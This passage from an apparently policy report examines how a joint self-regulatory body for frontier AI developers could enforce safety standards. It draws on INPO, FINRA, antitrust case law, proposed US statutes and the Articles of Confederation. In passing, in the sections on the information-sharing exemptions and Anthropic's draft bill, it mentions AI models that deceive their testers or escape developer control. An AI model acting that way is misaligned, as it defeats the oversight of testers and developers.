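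Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The evidence is harder to interpret than the chemical data because every American nuclear operator belonged, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. INPO was probably effective, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to it.

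### FINRA and the power to end a broker's business

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, has the strongest penalties of the three because Congress made membership almost unavoidable. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that regulate their own members under government supervision. Federal law now requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to one. FINRA is the only general association, so a broker that loses its membership generally can't stay in business.

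FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers took over part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory work. The association could already write rules and discipline members, subject to the "ultimate control" of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a critical Cato Institute paper. The commission must approve most of FINRA's rules. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the commission and finally to a federal court.

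This supervision also protects the public from a self-regulator that is too close to its members. In 1996 the commission censured the older association for failing to police dealers on its Nasdaq market, who had gained too much influence over the association. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on oversight over five years. No government agency could discipline the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI in this way, although its supporters modeled it on FINRA.

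FINRA can fine firms, suspend or expel them, and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered the firm to pay customers about $13 million more. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. A fine on that scale is serious, but it would not deter a member that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter from a breach that was hard to detect.

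In 2011, a federal appeals court decided that FINRA had no authority to sue for unpaid fines. FINRA's predecessor had expelled a small New York broker and fined the firm and its owner $1 million, which they didn't pay. FINRA can still keep people who owe it money out of the industry, and that is usually enough to make them pay if they want to return. Even a self-regulator backed by statute therefore relies largely on exclusion to get its fines paid. A purely private body can write an agreement that lets it sue for fines, though a court might treat them as penalties and refuse to enforce them.

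### The Alpine Securities case

FINRA's power to expel members has also been in dispute. In 2022 one of its panels ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, for misusing customers' money and charging them unreasonable fees. Alpine stayed in business while it appealed. The next year FINRA started a faster proceeding, alleging tens of thousands of violations of an order to stop such conduct. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution doesn't let a private organisation exercise this kind of government power.

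In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could continue its proceeding against Alpine but couldn't expel the firm until the commission had reviewed the decision. The court was concerned that the firm might otherwise close before any government official had looked at the case. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in 2025.

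The case matters to anyone who wants Congress to create a FINRA for AI. If the law made membership a condition of releasing frontier models, expulsion would be a severe penalty, but courts might insist on government review before it took effect. A year-long review would be too slow for an industry that releases models every few months. Congress could require a decision within weeks, or let the regulator itself halt a release during the review. A private body without such a law could expel a developer much faster, but the developer could keep releasing models.

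### How AI developers compare

The three industries differed in ways that affected how well their penalties worked. The table compares them with AI developers in late 2026.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Brokerage | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong; one accident could threaten every plant | Moderate; customers can blame one firm | Moderate, but a catastrophe could make it very strong |
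| Rivalry between members | Considerable | Weak; most utilities had regional monopolies when INPO began | Strong | Very strong |
| Observability | Good for emissions, poor for management | Good for inspectors, poor for the public | Fairly good; firms must keep detailed records | Poor, except where evaluators have access |
| State backing | Weak for the codes themselves | Regulator could close plants | Statute makes membership nearly compulsory | Weak |

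As with nuclear utilities, a disaster at one AI developer could bring harsh regulation on all of them. Amodei made a similar point when he asked every frontier company to treat the break-in at Hugging Face as its own. But utilities seldom competed for customers, so an operator lost nothing by helping another run its reactor safely. If OpenAI had an accident, Anthropic might suffer from the public's fear of AI, but it might also win OpenAI's customers. This competition makes INPO's peer inspections hard for AI developers to copy.

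The AI industry resembles the chemical industry more closely, and this comparison is less encouraging. Both industries turned to self-regulation when the public was losing confidence in them, and both wrote promises that let members choose their own targets. AI developers are harder to check than chemical companies. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law made every large plant report its emissions in the same way. They doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries, and no comparable inventory exists for skipped tests or accidents at AI companies. If a joint body's members improved no faster than outsiders, it might take years to find out.

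AI developers are most like brokers in two respects: they compete hard, and evidence of a breach depends heavily on the firm's own records. FINRA shows that a self-regulatory organisation can penalize fierce rivals, but it has its own inspectors, a government agency overseeing it and a law that leaves an expelled firm almost no way to stay in business as a broker. The Standards Authority would start with none of these unless it hired inspectors. Until a law changes that, its best substitutes would be deposits that members can't easily withdraw and a certificate that members' largest customers insist on.

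## What competition law forbids and what statutes can add

Deposits, certificates and expulsion all depend on agreements between competitors, which American law has restricted since Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts enforce the section only against unreasonable restraints.

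### How courts apply section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay a model hasn't made one, so Anthropic could postpone a training run by six weeks with little risk. If it promised OpenAI the delay on condition that OpenAI did the same, the two companies would have made an agreement.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them or what effects they had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or impose "naked" limits on output, meaning limits that aren't part of a wider joint project.

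Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. First, the challenger must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies must then show that the agreement benefits competition, perhaps by giving customers something no company could have offered alone. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Most challengers fail at the first step, so the outcome depends heavily on which rule the court applies.

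Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. If a joint delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $240 million and the damages would be $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal agencies choose not to. As Felstead points out, a developer's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court, to avoid years of litigation.

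### Four agreements compared

Sharing safety research carries less legal risk than any other agreement a joint body could make. If one developer tells the others how attackers got around its safeguards, they can all fix their models and go on competing over everything else. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such technical information with discussions of capabilities, release timing and investment in training, which come closer to the legal limit. An accident report can contain both kinds of information, so the body's staff might have to remove details about unreleased models before passing it on.

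Antitrust officials pay attention even to narrow exchanges. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their technology. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wouldn't discuss the case but said his team monitored such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

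Common tests are usually lawful too, because they help customers compare models, but some members may use them against a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association considered whether its model code should approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won by 394 votes to 390. They had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability. It accepted that private standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedure prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

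Meta could make a similar complaint if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a test that no openly downloadable model could pass. The three companies could reasonably answer that a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But their defense would be much stronger if independent experts had written the test.

A joint limit on the pace of development is far riskier, because developers would be agreeing to offer customers less or to make them wait longer. A court could easily call this a naked limit on output. Holland & Knight note that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

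*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it difficult for the developers to argue in their defence that speed is dangerous. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may defend an agreement by arguing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. In 1990 the Court also ruled that a worthwhile cause did not excuse lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take new cases until the city paid them more for defending poor people.

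These decisions leave room for safety rules. The engineers could have agreed on how strong a bridge must be and still competed on the price of designing one. A common test for AI models is like that strength rule, while a limit on the speed of development is more like the engineers' ban on discussing prices, because it removes one of the main ways developers compete.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. That is a reasonable argument, since competition for customers does little to protect anyone else. But most people endangered by a badly designed bridge aren't the engineer's clients either, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument in 1978.

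Felstead also applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. He sees little risk if each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, but a serious one if they formally promise each other to pause. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

Competition law can forbid competitors from jointly refusing to deal with companies that don't comply with their rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), makers of women's dresses had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild had almost everything that a strong joint body needs. It sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books, fined members who broke the rules and had a tribunal to decide whether a dress was a copy. The Supreme Court described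 the guild as "an extra-governmental agency" and held the boycott unlawful even if copying was wrong.

A safety rationale doesn't necessarily excuse a boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval based on tests influenced by the company's competitors, and that gas utilities wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

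| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Rule of reason; usually lawful | Details of unreleased models, launch dates or spending |
| Common tests | Rule of reason; usually lawful | Control by members with a commercial interest in the result |
| Joint limit on pace | May be illegal per se | Mutual promises, fixed waiting periods and penalties |
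| Refusal to deal with non-compliers | May be illegal per se if the group controls something rivals need | Participation by cloud companies or other suppliers |

### Effective penalties carry more legal risk

A pause would need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors. Felstead observes that these features would also prove that competitors had made an agreement. A text like the Dumfries House Principles carries very little legal risk because it contains no commitments.

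The law on expulsion creates a similar difficulty. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops, expelled a member without a hearing, and the shop sued. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that the expulsion wasn't illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something the shop needed to compete. The shop could still buy from the cooperative as a non-member, but it lost its share of the profits.

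A joint body runs little legal risk in expelling a member if membership isn't worth much. If banks and hospitals bought only certified models, losing a certificate would be a real penalty, but a court would also examine much more closely why the body had withdrawn it.

Denying developers computing power would be an even stronger penalty. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent out the computers on which other companies train models. If they agreed to refuse service to any developer that skipped its safety tests, few developers could skip them. But such an agreement would closely resemble the dressmakers' boycott, and the three companies would be cutting off competitors. Each could refuse on its own with much less legal risk, though the others could then take the customer it had turned away.

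Even generous membership benefits can create antitrust risk. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a consortium access to its Mythos Preview model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument in the journal ProMarket that this arrangement could violate section 1. A company may normally choose its own customers, so the argument would be much stronger if the members had helped decide which companies to exclude.

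A joint body can reduce the risk that its penalties break competition law by having people who don't work for its members decide cases under published criteria, and by allowing appeals. It can also publish its findings and let each customer decide how to respond. These precautions would probably help with a fine for skipping a test, because the test is lawful, but they would help less with a fine for exceeding a limit on development speed, because the limit itself may be illegal.

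### Ways to get protection

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if found liable. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that much safety research could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that reduce a demonstrated risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

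Congress extended the Act to standards organisations in 2004, which might help the planned Standards Authority. To qualify, an organisation needs open and balanced procedures, consensus, due process and appeals. A body run by three leading developers might not meet those conditions. Even if it did, the extension protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it, which have far more money for plaintiffs to pursue.

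Developers can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The letter can reassure members and may persuade a court, but the department can later change its position, and a customer or a state can still sue.

General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They began asking the public about a replacement in February 2026. The old guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. AI Central reports that one research group has proposed 25% for joint research. Neither limit would cover a body that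 included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose combined share is presumably much higher.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption could cover a report about an AI model that attacks other systems, but it wouldn't obviously cover one about a model that deceives its testers. The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has included an extension to 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate the bill when 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep the extension.

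Official encouragement gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that they had no immunity because they hadn't obtained the approval that the law required. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, and the president signed the September accord. Under the Court's reasoning, neither would excuse an agreement that broke the Sherman Act.

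A state can authorize private companies to restrict competition, but it has to supervise them. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board argued that it was exempt from federal antitrust law because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that a board controlled by active competitors is exempt only if state officials who don't compete in the market review the substance of its decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

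If California gave powers to a safety body run by AI developers, it would need officials who understood frontier models well enough to overrule the body. Self-regulation appeals largely because governments lack such people. The state could partly avoid this difficulty by giving the powers to an organisation that developers don't control.

The most reliable protection from antitrust liability is a law that specifies what every developer must do. Developers that obey a legal duty to stop training at a certain threshold aren't conspiring with each other. They may also lobby for such a law together. The US Supreme Court has allowed competitors to do this since a 1961 case about railways' campaign against truckers, even when the law would hurt their rivals.

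### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't think they needed a waiver.

The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the talks as cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development. Lehane was probably right about the talks he described. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on pace, which carries much greater legal risk, so he had good reason to ask for protection first.

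The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Two former Biden administration officials were also sceptical. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

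Kanter's answer works well for accident reports and common tests, but it doesn't help a company that believes safety requires a joint slowdown, which he and Ferguson would probably challenge.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of its antitrust work, said in mid-September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He was considering updating 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This was a much larger request than Amodei's for a narrow waiver covering conversations.

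Neither agency appears to have granted a waiver or issued guidance on safety agreements by early December. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on how prosecutors would judge companies' use of AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo cites the White House Accord's advice on internal controls and that prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme. This gives companies a modest legal reason to follow the Accord, but the memo creates no new duties and covers each company's own conduct rather than agreements with competitors.

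In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about AI systems that escape human control, dangers from cyberattacks or biology, and Chinese companies' efforts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but its fate was still uncertain in the autumn. The exemption would help a joint body exchange warnings but, as described, wouldn't permit a limit on the pace of AI development.

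Most antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies let safety outweigh harm to competition, they would soon have to consider other social goals too. That warning is a good argument against asking the FTC to decide how fast AI should advance, but it is less persuasive against asking Congress, which regularly weighs such goals.

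### Whether the developers are forming a cartel

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the large American labs of forming a cartel. He objected mainly to who would write the rules, arguing that if AI is as consequential as the labs say, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write its rules under an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative adds a financial motive. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on training, and several are losing money. If they all slowed down, each could cut its spending without fear that a rival would overtake it.

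The magazine compares Amodei's plan with the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let American industries write their own codes of competition with protection from antitrust law. It also says that railway cartels lobbied for a law requiring published rates, which made secret discounts easier to catch. Inspectors would likewise make secret breaches of a safety agreement easier to catch. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the members have agreed to, and inspection records alone won't be enough to tell whether a delay prevented accidents or just saved money.

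The developers have some good replies to the suspicion that they are forming a cartel. Anthropic delayed its own training without asking its rivals to do the same, which a company trying to form a cartel would have little reason to do. The labs have also asked publicly for government rules, while most cartels operate in secret. And Anthropic's proposed legislation would spare small companies. The framework it published in June would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

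These replies don't fully answer Gomez, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still write rules that suit itself. Calling the developers a cartel is premature because nobody has yet shown that they agreed on a limit. The accusation would become much more plausible if they adopted a limit in private, exempted their own practices or kept outsiders from seeing the evidence.

A court may soon have to consider the question. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay the day he published it, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,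 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

The subscribers' case looks difficult. The executives endorsed a general idea, but none promised a particular delay, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before makes it harder to show that anyone lost anything. A joint body that adopted a written speed limit would give future plaintiffs much better evidence. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an unlawful agreement.

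The same month, four non-profits sued for nearly the opposite result. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property. If the non-profits won, the developers would all have to stop without having agreed to do so, but a court order that broad seems unlikely.

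### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more explicit than the Sherman Act about agreements on pace. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, a safety body would want its members to do more to protect the public, but an agreement on pace would still restrict technical development.

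Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions they need and don't eliminate competition. Common tests could probably satisfy these conditions. A limit on pace would delay progress, and although it could still promote progress overall by preventing a disaster, that would be hard to prove. Standards also get the most favourable treatment under the Commission's 2023 guidelines when anyone can help to write them and nobody has to follow them, so a joint body that made its standard binding would lose that treatment.

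### Statutes that could back a private body

Some laws already make developers' own promises enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A penalty that size would hardly deter a developer that could gain $500 million a quarter by skipping tests, but the law lets someone outside the company act when the company ignores its own framework.

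The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers. In the autumn it opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a developer told customers that it followed a joint body's standard when it didn't, the FTC might be able to treat this as deception. It couldn't force a developer to promise to follow the standard, and it has limited legal power to fine a first offender.

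Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Auditors approved by a private body could conduct these audits if they met the state's conditions. Tam's *United States*, a survey of state and federal rules, also notes that New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027 and that federal proposals for mandatory audits have not yet become law.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A joint body designated under the bill could penalise a developer by refusing or revoking certification, without asking competitors to boycott it. The developer could still sell its models but would face lawsuits without that protection. A lenient certifier could protect careless developers at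 their victims' expense, so the attorney general would need the power to revoke that certifier's designation.

AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. The state could enforce these requirements against auditors, but the bill would not make developers' promises enforceable. It would still help with the conflicts of interest that critics see in the evaluators at Anthropic, because the state rather than the developer would set the rules.

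At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would require developers of the largest models to publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. The Standards Authority could perhaps become one of those organisations or write standards for them, but it would first have to show that it was independent of the companies that created it.

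Trahan's office originally said the bill would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Her revised outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The new version would leave companies with more sets of rules to follow but make it harder for a weak federal law to undo stronger state ones. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form the party's work on AI will take.

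Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require developers to test their models and have registered evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The disaster would have to be one that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

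Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The criticism has some force, because the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. But review by a judge would also make it harder for an administration to punish a developer it disliked, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after the Pentagon banned it in February.

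The European Union can already impose much larger fines than California. Under its AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $70 billion in revenue could face a fine of about $2.1 billion, close to the $2.2 billion needed to deter the breach in the earlier example. The fine is for breaching the Act, not a private agreement, but a joint body could write its standard so that a member that broke it would probably be breaking the Act too. Australia's November 2026 plan for a public regulator would help a private body only if the regulator enforced or recognised the body's standards.

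| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it makes or would make enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | A developer's own safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An annual independent compliance audit |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Conditions for certification; certified developers gain protection in lawsuits |
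| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Auditors' registration and independence |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed federal law | Risk plans, incident reports and outside verification |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Testing and evaluation; a judge could halt a model in extreme cases |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Duties on general-purpose models, backed by large fines |

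These laws and proposals mostly cover testing, reporting and auditing, which competitors can already agree on with fairly little legal risk. A joint limit on the pace of development needs legal backing much more. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps to build its successor, and Congress could provide that backing by making the wait compulsory. Until such a law exists, a joint body can probably enforce a testing standard, but its members would take a serious legal risk if they also enforced a limit on pace.

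## Confederations: a centre that can only ask its members

A joint body without a statute to back it depends on its members to pay its costs and carry out its decisions. The United States worked this way from 1781 to 1789 under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Congress could decide how many soldiers the thirteen states needed, but it had to ask the states for the soldiers and the money.

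### What Congress could and could not do

The *Articles of Confederation* (Teaching American History) allowed Congress to declare war, make treaties, borrow money and settle disputes between states. Each state kept every power that the Articles did not expressly give to Congress, including the power to tax. Ferguson (1961), in *The Power of the Purse*, explains that the states withheld this power to protect their sovereignty. As colonies, they had used their control of taxes to take authority from British governors, so they knew how much power came with it.

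Each state had one vote in Congress, although Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware. States paid their own delegates and could recall them at any time. Decisions on treaties, borrowing and the size of the army needed the votes of nine states, so a state could help block one by not sending anyone. In the winter of 1783, Congress waited for weeks until enough delegates had arrived to ratify the peace treaty with Britain. An amendment to the Articles needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures.

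Congress raised money through requisitions. It decided how much it needed, gave each state a quota and left the state's legislature to collect the taxes. The Articles based these quotas on the value of land and buildings, but nobody had reliable figures for that in wartime. *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (Grubb, 2008) compares several of Congress's requests and finds that they followed population instead, which was easier to estimate. The Articles called requisitions for troops "binding" but set no penalty for a state that ignored one.

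### What the states paid

Congress asked for $8 million for 1782. By around the end of that year it had received about $422,000, or 5%, according to an official account in Documenting the American South, an online historical archive.

| State | Quota | Paid | Share of quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | $217,000 | $38,000 | 17% |
| Pennsylvania | $1,121,000 | $108,000 | 10% |
| New Jersey | $486,000 | $40,000 | 8% |
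| Connecticut | $747,000 | $54,000 | 7% |
| Massachusetts | $1,308,000 | $93,000 | 7% |
| Maryland | $934,000 | $42,000 | 5% |
| Virginia | $1,308,000 | $36,000 | 3% |
| New York | $374,000 | $9,000 | 2% |
| New Hampshire | $374,000 | $3,000 | 1% |
| Delaware, Georgia and the Carolinas | $1,133,000 | Nothing | 0% |

The table makes some states look less willing to pay than they were, because British troops still held New York City and had only just left Georgia and South Carolina. States also kept paying old requisitions for years. Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*, concludes that over the whole period they paid "large portions" of what Congress asked for.

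But the states never paid as much as Congress wanted, and the shortage badly hurt the army. Dougherty notes that some 10,000 American soldiers died in camp from starvation, wounds or disease. After the war, the states were better able to raise money but less willing to give it to Congress.

In 1785 Congress asked the states for $3 million, four times as much as the year before (Macmillan, *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*). The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. In New Hampshire, town meetings refused to pay because people didn't have the money. Poverty doesn't explain every refusal. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, the states had enough resources to fund a national army but didn't, according to Cain and Dougherty's *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (1999). Boston merchants, who had the most to lose, paid for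 much of the militia that put the rebellion down.

### How single states blocked an import duty

In 1781 Congress tried to get an income of its own by asking the states for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) quotes the resolution, in which Congress called the duty "indispensably necessary" but could only recommend that the states allow it.

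Rhode Island refused to approve the duty in November 1782, objecting that it would fall hardest on states that depended on trade and that Congress would send collectors who didn't answer to the state. Virginia then withdrew its consent, and the plan failed. Yet Rhode Island was paying a larger share of its quota that year than any other state, so it probably wasn't just trying to avoid the expense. It could stop paying a requisition at any time, but it couldn't have taken back a power to tax without the other states' agreement.

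Congress tried again in 1783 with a weaker plan that limited the duty to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors. By 1786 New York was the only state still blocking it. New York earned a great deal from its own duties on goods coming through its port and would agree only on terms that Congress rejected.

People in New Jersey bought many of those goods and so helped fund New York's government. For that reason, New Jersey's legislature had voted to pay nothing towards the requisition of 1785 until New York accepted the national duty. Congress sent three delegates, including Charles Pinckney of South Carolina, to plead with the legislature. New Jersey withdrew its refusal but still didn't pay. Pinckney later called the Articles a "miserable, feeble mockery of government", according to *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019).

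### Hamilton's argument

Alexander Hamilton had collected New York's requisitions for part of 1782, so he knew how little they brought in. In late 1787 he explained why in two newspaper essays supporting a new constitution, *Federalist No. 15* and *No. 16*. His argument, most of which is in the first essay, has four premises.

1. A law needs a penalty for disobedience. Without one, a command is only advice.
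2. Courts can penalize individuals, but a penalty on a whole state requires military force against it.
3. The centre will therefore seldom penalize a state, and each state will judge every request by its own immediate interests and comply when it suits them.
4. When some states pay less than their share, the others ask why they should do more, and they cut their own payments.

Hamilton concluded that support for the union would decline until the central government could no longer function. He proposed a central government that deals directly with individuals, which the Constitution of 1787 adopted.

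In *The Federalist Papers* No. 16, Hamilton writes that a state doesn't need to defy the centre openly. If a measure depends on the state legislatures, "they have only not to act, or to act evasively", and it fails. Most of the states' defections under the Articles of Confederation were of this kind. States paid late or in part, and few announced that they would not pay.

### Whether a command without a penalty is only advice

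Hamilton claimed that the states had only received advice, which is hard to reconcile with their payments. Suppose a payment of $100 buys defence worth $300 to the union, spread equally over thirteen states. The paying state gets back only about $23 of that defence, so it does better to keep its money whatever the others do. Dougherty develops a more general model of this problem and finds that typically one state, or none, should contribute, but many more did.

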